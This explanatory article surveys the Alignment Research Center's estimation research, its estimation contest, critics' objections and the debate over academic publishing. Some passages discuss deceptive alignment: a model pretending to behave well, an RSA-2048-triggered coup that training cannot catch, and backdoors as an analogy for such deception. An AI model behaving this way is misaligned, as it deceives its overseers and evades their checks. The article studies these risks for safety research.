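Multiplying by a weight matrix W is easy, because means μ become Wμ and covariances Σ become WΣWᵀ, with similar rules for higher orders. The nonlinear function is harder to handle. A Gaussian value with mean zero and standard deviation σ has an average of σ/√(2π) after ReLU, so the means after the first layer can be calculated exactly, but the values are no longer Gaussian and later layers mix them. Wu and colleagues therefore approximate the nonlinear function by a series of polynomials and use the series to calculate the new cumulants from the old ones. They keep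 cumulants only up to some order K. A larger K gives a more accurate answer but takes longer.

For a network of width n, sampling reaches a mean squared error of order ε² in time of order n²/ε². The basic version of the new method matches this. A faster version stores the higher cumulants in a compressed form and takes time of order n/ε². If ε² = 1/n², for example, sampling takes on the order of n⁴ operations and the faster method n³. The theorem holds as the width grows, for a fixed number of layers and polynomial activation functions. The faster bound also requires ε² to be at most of order 1/n², so it doesn't cover rough estimates.

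Wu and colleagues also tested the method on ReLU networks, which the theorem does not cover. On networks with 4 hidden layers and a width of 256, it beat sampling at computing budgets spanning seven orders of magnitude, in some cases by a factor of more than 100. Its advantage was larger when they estimated the probabilities of rarer outputs. This is encouraging because ARC most wants to measure rare failures, and because its earlier simple method based on independence had done worse than importance sampling in experiments on small language models. Importance sampling tries unusual inputs more often and corrects for having done so.

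The main results, however, concern untrained networks. Random weights contain no learned structure, so the estimator needs no explanation π, and the experiment does not address ARC's hardest problem. Wu and colleagues did use their estimates to train a network, but they trained it to imitate one with random weights. In 2025 ARC reported partial progress on networks with one very wide hidden layer and a trained second layer. Winer wrote that ARC did not fully understand a single non-trivial problem in which structure has to be identified and passed to an estimator. AlgZoo is ARC's collection of tiny trained networks, one of which has only 432 parameters. Christiano said in 2026 that explaining these models would be a huge milestone.

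### The White-Box Estimation Challenge

ARC acknowledged that the method also breaks down as layers are added, and launched a contest with the company AIcrowd to find something better. Entrants had to estimate the average output of random ReLU networks as accurately as possible within a fixed computing budget. They could use any method, including sampling, and any amount of help from language models. ARC strongly expected the best possible algorithms to avoid sampling entirely.

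In Phase 1 the networks were 256 wide and 32 layers deep, and the best methods tended to be variations of sampling, according to AIcrowd's *Phase 2 of the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge is live* (2026). *A Technique Census of Phase 1* (jamesrahenry, 2026), an entrant's survey of the published methods made with help from a language model, describes a mechanistic entry that had 77% less error than one of ARC's own algorithms. Its error was still about eight times that of a method that ran a carefully spaced set of inputs through the network. This comparison favors the second method, because the mechanistic entry used only about 0.5 billion of the 272 billion operations allowed. But entrants had found no good way to use the rest, since tracking more cumulants quickly required much more computation and did not make the approach competitive at that depth.

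These results don't refute the matching sampling principle, which concerns the best estimator that exists, not the best one found in a few weeks. The winning methods were also much more sophisticated than the plain random sampling to which the principle refers. But the results do show that ARC's advantage over sampling depends on the networks being wide and shallow. For Phase 2, AIcrowd changed the networks to 1,024 wide and 16 layers deep to make methods like ARC's more competitive. Submissions closed on 17 October 2026, and the winners of the phase's $100,000 in prizes were due to be announced in mid-November. ARC reserved $20,000 of that for the most enlightening method, and said in its *Algorithmic contribution prize guidelines* that it was less interested in entries that rely heavily on sampling.

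### Which facts need explaining?

Even a method that worked on deep random networks would not answer the objections David Matolcsi raised in 2025. Matolcsi, who worked on ARC's theory from October 2023 to January 2025, had come to doubt that the full plan could succeed. He worried most about facts that have no explanation inside the model. The language model GPT-2 follows "Barack" with "Obama" because the two words appear together in its training data, and its weights contain no deeper reason. An explanation therefore has to take some facts as given. But if it can also take as given that the model behaves well whenever people ask it to, it will never expose a model that is only pretending to behave well. Matolcsi saw no principled way to decide which facts an explanation may take as given.

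Matolcsi had a related worry about how a computer would search for explanations. Suppose a model has learned that apples fall and that the Moon orbits the Earth, but not that gravity accounts for both. A search that rewards deeper explanations might use up its budget rediscovering Newton's theory before it reached anything to do with deception. Matolcsi thought ARC had to solve this problem to explain anything interesting, and that it didn't know how. An ARC researcher first replied that these questions would be easier to tackle once ARC had a working notion of explanation, then agreed that no realistic application could avoid the problem of brute facts.

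When Matolcsi was at ARC, its researchers had considered treating some logical facts as inexplicable, such as that a queen in chess is worth nine pawns. Since returning in 2026, Christiano has said that ARC intends to explain everything in a purely computational system. Given a chess-playing model and a particular opponent, for instance, it should be possible to estimate how much losing the queen reduces the model's chance of winning more accurately than by playing out games. The search is now for one explanation, about as large as the model, that captures the structure the model has learned, so it is no longer necessary to decide which details deserve an explanation. The estimator handles the endless unstructured details by spending more time on each question.

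Brute facts are then needed only for data from the outside world, and Christiano prefers the simplest ones that will do. It takes very few parameters to express the fact that "Obama" follows "Barack". The fact that a certain model always behaves well is about as complicated as the model itself, so a search for simple facts would not settle on it. Winer adds that training has optimised a model's parameters to look good to people, and possibly to fool them. Nothing has optimised nature in that way, so it is safe to learn about the data from samples.

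These replies are clearer than what ARC had in 2025. Christiano admits that they also make the task larger, because ARC now has to explain all of a model's learned structure. He concedes that a version of Matolcsi's second problem remains, which is how to decide which facts about the data to learn. He proposes learning whatever helps predict the model's performance, but ARC can't test that proposal until it can explain networks in purely computational settings.

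Another of Matolcsi's objections remains open. A model might behave well until it sees the prime factors of RSA-2048, a large number published as a factoring challenge, and then attempt a coup. It could recognise the factors by multiplying them. But any distribution of test inputs that developers could construct would give those factors a negligible probability. Even a perfect estimate of the risk would be so close to zero that training against it would barely affect the model. ARC acknowledged the problem, and Matolcsi knew of no proposed solution.

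Another critic, commenting on an overview by ARC's Jacob Hilton, questioned the foundation of the plan. The critic thought independence assumptions were worth studying but saw little evidence that a theory of neural networks should be built on them. The comment compared ARC to the physicist Stephen Wolfram, who hopes to derive all of physics from simple grid-based programs called cellular automata. The critic wanted more experiments and asked which independence assumption would account for the random texture of a cat's fur in an image model. Hilton called the comment probably the best critique of ARC's agenda he had read. He agreed that ARC had focused too much on its most specific formal ideas, but defended the search for a mathematical notion of explanation.

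Christiano describes ARC's 2026 answers as less ambiguous and more falsifiable. The matching sampling principle supports that description, because anyone can check whether an estimator beats sampling. The critic doubted whether independence assumptions can capture what networks learn. Success on random networks is weak evidence either way, because those networks have learned nothing.

### Two bets and their odds

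In "Returning to ARC", Christiano reduces the agenda to two bets. The first is that all computational phenomena have good explanations. The second, which he considers much riskier, is that finding an explanation is not much harder than finding the phenomenon. Mathematicians have discovered thousands of surprising patterns by hand and have reliably explained them by hand too. Gradient descent now produces far more complicated behaviour, and Christiano hopes it can also produce the explanations. He puts the chance of this at less than 50%.

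Nobody could read the explanations, and the resulting tools would never show directly that a model was trying to take over. But developers could use them to estimate the probability that an investigation of some incident would find something horribly wrong, and Christiano expects that probability to rise sharply if a takeover attempt began. Someone would still have to define which outcomes are good, and Winer considers this the most neglected part of ARC's agenda.

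Christiano gives ARC roughly a 10% chance of achieving its most ambitious goals before broadly superhuman AI makes its researchers obsolete. Including smaller benefits, he estimates that its work over the next few years will reduce the risk of an AI takeover by a couple of percent in relative terms, for example from 20% to 19.6%. He thinks that is a lot for one small organisation. If the approach is going to fail, he sees a significant probability that ARC will find out within 6 to 12 months.

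## The dispute over writing for academics

ARC first published much of its work as public documents, blog posts or preprints. People who work on AI safety have argued for years over whether this is good enough or whether they should write for machine learning academics.

### Christiano on universities and communication

In *AMA*, a question-and-answer session on LessWrong shortly after Christiano announced ARC in 2021, someone asked him whether new PhD graduates in AI safety should try to become professors. He thought anyone who didn't want to train students should work outside a university. He would "certainly lean away from university" for the kind of research he wanted to do himself. He gave the same answer for work on aligning large models, which benefits from resources and some connection to customers.

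Christiano thought more highly of academic training. He advised newcomers to do academic research in any vaguely relevant area, so that they would prove a few things, design a few algorithms and get stuck on a few problems. He had found final projects in graduate classes surprisingly valuable, as faculty helped him see which problems were important.

Christiano guessed that alignment researchers should spend 5–10% of their time on public communication, which could include papers, podcasts and informal posts. He thought talking one-to-one with researchers and practitioners was "way more valuable than broadcast communication". He heard about most papers by word of mouth, and rarely found much of value when he browsed arXiv or conference proceedings. If ARC found a good algorithm, he planned to get AI companies to adopt it by describing it publicly, talking to their staff and helping them implement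 it. He did not say in the session when a paper is worth writing.

Another questioner asked him to imagine that, a hundred years later, his research had made the world worse. He thought it most plausible that he had crowded out people who would have done better work. They might feel they had to engage with his writing to be taken seriously, or the field might look like "a confused mess with sloppy standards" partly because of him. He might also claim ideas in a way that made it harder for others to get credit for developing them. He admitted that he had written up much less than he wanted to. He could imagine ARC eventually doing a quarter to half as much work on clarifying, communicating and setting priorities as on new research.

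### The case for papers

In August 2022 a LessWrong user urged people to put the best research from LessWrong and the Alignment Forum on arXiv. Google Scholar lists preprints and counts their citations, so they can reach researchers who never visit the forums. One commenter had summarized evidence for companies and governments as a consultant, and had almost always left out anything that Google Scholar and similar databases did not index.

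The post suggested that the ELK report should perhaps be on arXiv, though the post's author had not read it and was going by the title. A commenter who largely agreed with the post called ELK "a bit rambly" and wondered whether something much better would replace it within two years. The criticisms that follow concerned research outside academia in general rather than ARC's work specifically.

In March 2023 an academic computer scientist described several conversations with safety researchers outside academia. The researchers said they could just talk to each other, and that they already worked with everyone they wanted to talk to. The academic answered that they were missing people they didn't know, some of whom might have valuable expertise. The researchers then said they didn't know how to write machine-learning papers and had no time to learn. The academic concluded that funders should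 require grant recipients to produce work that outsiders could follow.

The same critic suggested that not publishing creates a "moat" around a research area, because newcomers have to approach the people already working on it, who never have to face a more skilled competitor. When readers objected, the critic denied accusing anyone of bad motives and said the point was the effect of the researchers' behaviour.

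A supporter who wrote for both journals and forums added that people can easily mistake forum work for progress when expert reviewers would quickly show that it is incomplete or repeats known results. The supporter also argued that authors do the work of publishing while most of the benefit goes to others, so authors who consider only their own interests will publish too little.

The complaint about a moat does not fit the ELK report well. ARC published it openly, answered questions and paid strangers to propose solutions. These critics also did not identify an ARC result that was already known. The risk that relevant experts will miss the work is more plausible, since a Google document is hard to find for someone who doesn't know it exists.

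### The replies

Some defenders of forum research thought the critics underestimated the work of producing papers. One mathematician with 28 papers on arXiv said submitting a paper usually took less than 15 minutes. Turning a post into a paper can take far longer. One author spent perhaps 20 hours writing a post about why people study the foundations of agency, then logged 89 hours converting it, and a colleague spent another 20 to 60. The colleague thought much of this extra time had improved the work, though some of it went on margins and diagrams. Another paper, on how measures fail once people optimise for them, also began as a forum post and had been cited more than 50 times.

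ArXiv may reject even a good post. Its moderators rejected a detailed analysis of how small neural networks abruptly learn to generalise, then rejected it again after the author had it professionally typeset. A moderator had reportedly liked the content. Another commenter advised against submitting any work that had taken less than about 300 hours.

A safety researcher who works on neuroscience argued that, for some people and projects, aiming at a machine-learning conference could halve the useful work they did, or reduce it further if it changed what they chose to study. Academics themselves complain that colleagues chase fashionable topics and split results into too many papers. The researcher believed that blog posts and conversations had reached far more neuroscientists than journal articles would have. The supporter of publication replied that few people are so proactive, and that people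 without a PhD find it harder to be taken seriously if they have no formal publications.

*The role of academia in AI Safety* argues the opposite, that publishing papers forces researchers to offer concrete solutions to concrete problems. One commenter replied that academia might solve alignment in a hundred years, but the world needs a solution in ten. Academics have to publish, so they study what they can do with current systems and pick subproblems they can solve quickly. The commenter thought the field needed a few "Paul Christiano level researchers" more than it needed many very good ones.

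Others wanted safety researchers to define problems and academics to solve them. One commenter objected that anyone who can simplify alignment without losing what matters may already have done the hardest part.

The two sides had moved closer by the end. The supporter of journals endorsed starting with a preprint, which brings much of the benefit without the burden of review. Authors could also submit the preprint to a journal for comments and decide later whether to finish the process. If they stop at a preprint, they mainly lose feedback from people who have no reason to be kind.

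### What ARC has published

ARC has put some of its work through academic review. *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation* (Christiano, Hilton and colleagues, 2024) studies hidden changes that make a program misbehave on a particular input. It examines when a defender can detect that input, and relates this to how easily the program can be learned or scrambled. The preprint came out in September 2024, and the paper appeared in the proceedings of the 2025 Innovations in Theoretical Computer Science (ITCS) conference.

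The Alignment Research Center (ARC) explains in *Backdoors as an analogy for deceptive alignment* why it cared about this problem. An AI that behaves well in training so that it can misbehave later resembles a program with a backdoor. ARC acknowledges that the theorems are relevant to deceptive alignment only as far as the analogy holds. Referees could therefore check the mathematics without deciding whether it would help to align an AI.

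The paper also weakens the argument that academic incentives favour whatever researchers can test on current systems. The argument may hold for much of machine learning, but theoretical computer scientists routinely publish proofs about idealised problems. They are a more natural audience for some of ARC's work than the machine-learning researchers at the centre of the dispute.

| Work | First release | Form | What followed |
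|---|---|---|---|
| *Eliciting latent knowledge* | December 2021 | Public Google document | 197 contest proposals, experiments on language models and an impossibility proof by Friedl and colleagues |
| *Formalizing the Presumption of Independence* | 2022 | Preprint | An early version of the method Wu and colleagues developed in 2026 |
| *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation* | September 2024 | Preprint, then the ITCS 2025 proceedings | ARC's post on deceptive alignment |
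| Work on low probability estimation | Late 2024 | Blog post and paper | A talk by Hilton in October 2025 and further tests on rare outputs by Wu and colleagues |
| *Competing with sampling* | 2025 | Blog post | ARC's work on estimators that beat sampling |
| *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* | May 2026 | Preprint | The AIcrowd contest |

The ELK report was the least academic in form of the works in the table, yet many people outside ARC took it up. This counts against the claim that outsiders can't build on informal work, though ARC also paid prizes, which would attract attention to work in any format. Later experimenters had to set aside the case that worried ARC most, in which an AI uses concepts alien to humans. Their work shows that academics can use ARC's ideas, but that an important part of the problem can be lost when they do.

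### How well insiders understood the work

The strongest evidence that ARC's work was hard to follow comes from Matolcsi, who spent 15 months working on it. Soon after arriving, Matolcsi noticed that ARC had not written down many of its key questions. As a result, outsiders, including potential job applicants, knew little about the agenda. Matolcsi volunteered to write public explanations, and ARC was very supportive.

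Matolcsi kept putting off the posts because the drafts never described the plans in a way that sounded right to Christiano and Mark Xu, who understood them best. Matolcsi hoped to understand their thinking better with time but never fully did, and published the posts only after leaving, when further delay would have made the memories less reliable. Matolcsi accepted much of the blame for how little ARC had told the public.

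In response, an ARC researcher wrote that the posts described the overall plan and the common objections to it well. ARC also publicised them on its own blog, which is hard to reconcile with a deliberate attempt to keep outsiders away. But when Christiano answered the objections in detail in 2026, Matolcsi thanked him and reported having been away from the work too long to engage constructively, so ARC had lost the chance to test its new answers on one of its best-informed critics.

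Important ideas existed mainly in two people's heads, and a conference paper would not necessarily have solved that problem. Writing for strangers might have exposed it sooner, as advocates of papers suggest, but a careful blog post might have done so too.

Michael Winer's account of ARC's research in 2026 is clearer, partly because it is open about what is still vague. Winer, writing for ARC, admits that the group has no clear definition of "mechanistic" and warns readers that they will not fully understand the concept by the end. He also says that nobody has turned mechanistic anomaly detection into a well-defined conjecture, and he doubts that anyone at ARC can spell out how it would work. An academic referee would probably object to both gaps, but a new researcher can at least see that they are gaps. Matolcsi could not always tell whether a problem was unsolved, because Christiano or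 Xu might have had a solution that Matolcsi had failed to understand.

Hilton has described a tension between persuading outside sceptics and having "courage in our convictions". He thinks both have mattered in the history of science. As a compromise, he proposed looking for concrete cases that would quickly either make ARC abandon its intuitions or make them more convincing to others. He also proposed doing some work that did not depend on one particular idea of what an explanation is.

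*My Trip to the Alignment Research Center* (2025), by a visitor with a background in statistical physics, describes a change in this direction. ELK had made philosophical sense to the visitor but had been hard to turn into experiments on current models. Winer met the visitor at a workshop on AI and physics, then gave a talk at Yale and suggested a visit to ARC. During two weeks there, the visitor worked on small problems suited to a physicist and found them "astonishingly concrete". ARC seemed to run much like a university computer science lab, with regular meetings, talks and papers.

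The visitor also praised Neyman's blog post on the matching sampling principle. The visitor's account is only one friendly report, and it ends by encouraging readers to apply for jobs, but it suggests that a clear post about a precise problem can reach a scientist from another field. The workshop and the campus talk also mattered, because the one-to-one conversations Christiano prefers depend on people meeting first.

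### What machine-learning researchers liked

*What AI Safety Materials Do ML Researchers Find Compelling?* (Gates, 2022) reports a small pilot study that Gates ran with Collin Burns, who also led the first experiments on finding latent knowledge in language models. They randomly selected authors from three leading machine-learning conferences, and about 28 took part. Each read or watched eight introductions to AI safety and rated them from 1 to 7 on how much they liked them, agreed with them and found them informative.

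Jacob Steinhardt's *More is Different for AI* came first overall. Christiano's 2019 talk *Current work in AI Alignment*, an overview of research directions that predates ARC, came sixth. An essay by Ajeya Cotra, a co-author of the ELK report, came seventh, and a talk by Joe Carlsmith on existential risk came last. Gates and Burns thought highly of these three lower-ranked works and noted that they were popular among effective altruists. The researchers tended to prefer more technical, less philosophical material written by and for people in machine learning. They often criticized the texts for being speculative, relying on fear or lacking empirical evidence.

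The result supports the critics' view that writing for one audience may not work for another, but the ranking is rough. Gates's own talk came second, and participants could see who had produced each text. They also went through the material in a set order, so earlier items could have affected their reactions to later ones. The top two items had average liking ratings of 5.7 and 5.4. A reader calculated that if the true averages were equal, a gap at least that large would appear by chance about 29% of the time.

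Another reader pointed out that some of the better-liked texts were less direct about the risk of human extinction. The researchers may have disliked the message as much as the writing, and turning the same argument into a conference paper would not solve that. Gates and Burns did not test the ELK report or any other ARC text. They recommended more short technical introductions, published papers and problems that machine-learning researchers could start on immediately.

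### Giving academics problems to solve

Many academics are willing to work on alignment when someone offers funding and a suitable problem. The UK's AI Security Institute runs the Alignment Project, an international grant programme launched in July 2025. According to the institute's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*, the first round attracted more than 800 applications from 466 institutions in 42 countries. The institute shortlisted 101 and funded 60, in fields including mathematics, learning theory and economics. Partners have brought the total funding available to £27 million, including £5.6 million from OpenAI.

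Successful applicants include economists at Yale and MIT who study how rules and information affect behaviour, and Stanford researchers who want to make training more predictable. Expert reviewers assessed the full proposals, so these projects received outside criticism before the work began, whereas a conference referee sees a project only after most of the work is done.

Winer wants to give academics parts of ARC's agenda in a similar way. One researcher might extend Wu and colleagues' method from simple networks to transformers, the kind of network behind modern language models. Others might study Turing machines or a system from condensed matter physics. Each could use expertise that ARC lacks without first accepting its whole plan for alignment. Winer says ARC learns something important whenever it builds an estimator for a new kind of system.

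ARC has offered bounded problems to outsiders before. It ran a prize for two problems about filling in the missing entries of a matrix, and reported several useful submissions but no complete solution. The AIcrowd contest set a similarly precise task, and outsiders could show where ARC's approach fell short without understanding the whole agenda.

ARC's problems about real-world data are harder to share because they still require too much background, though Winer thinks some work could make them easier to hand over. He is less hopeful about finding outside help with the question of what an AI should be aligned to, because a researcher would need to know both how ARC's methods would work and the wider field of alignment, and he thinks few people currently know both.
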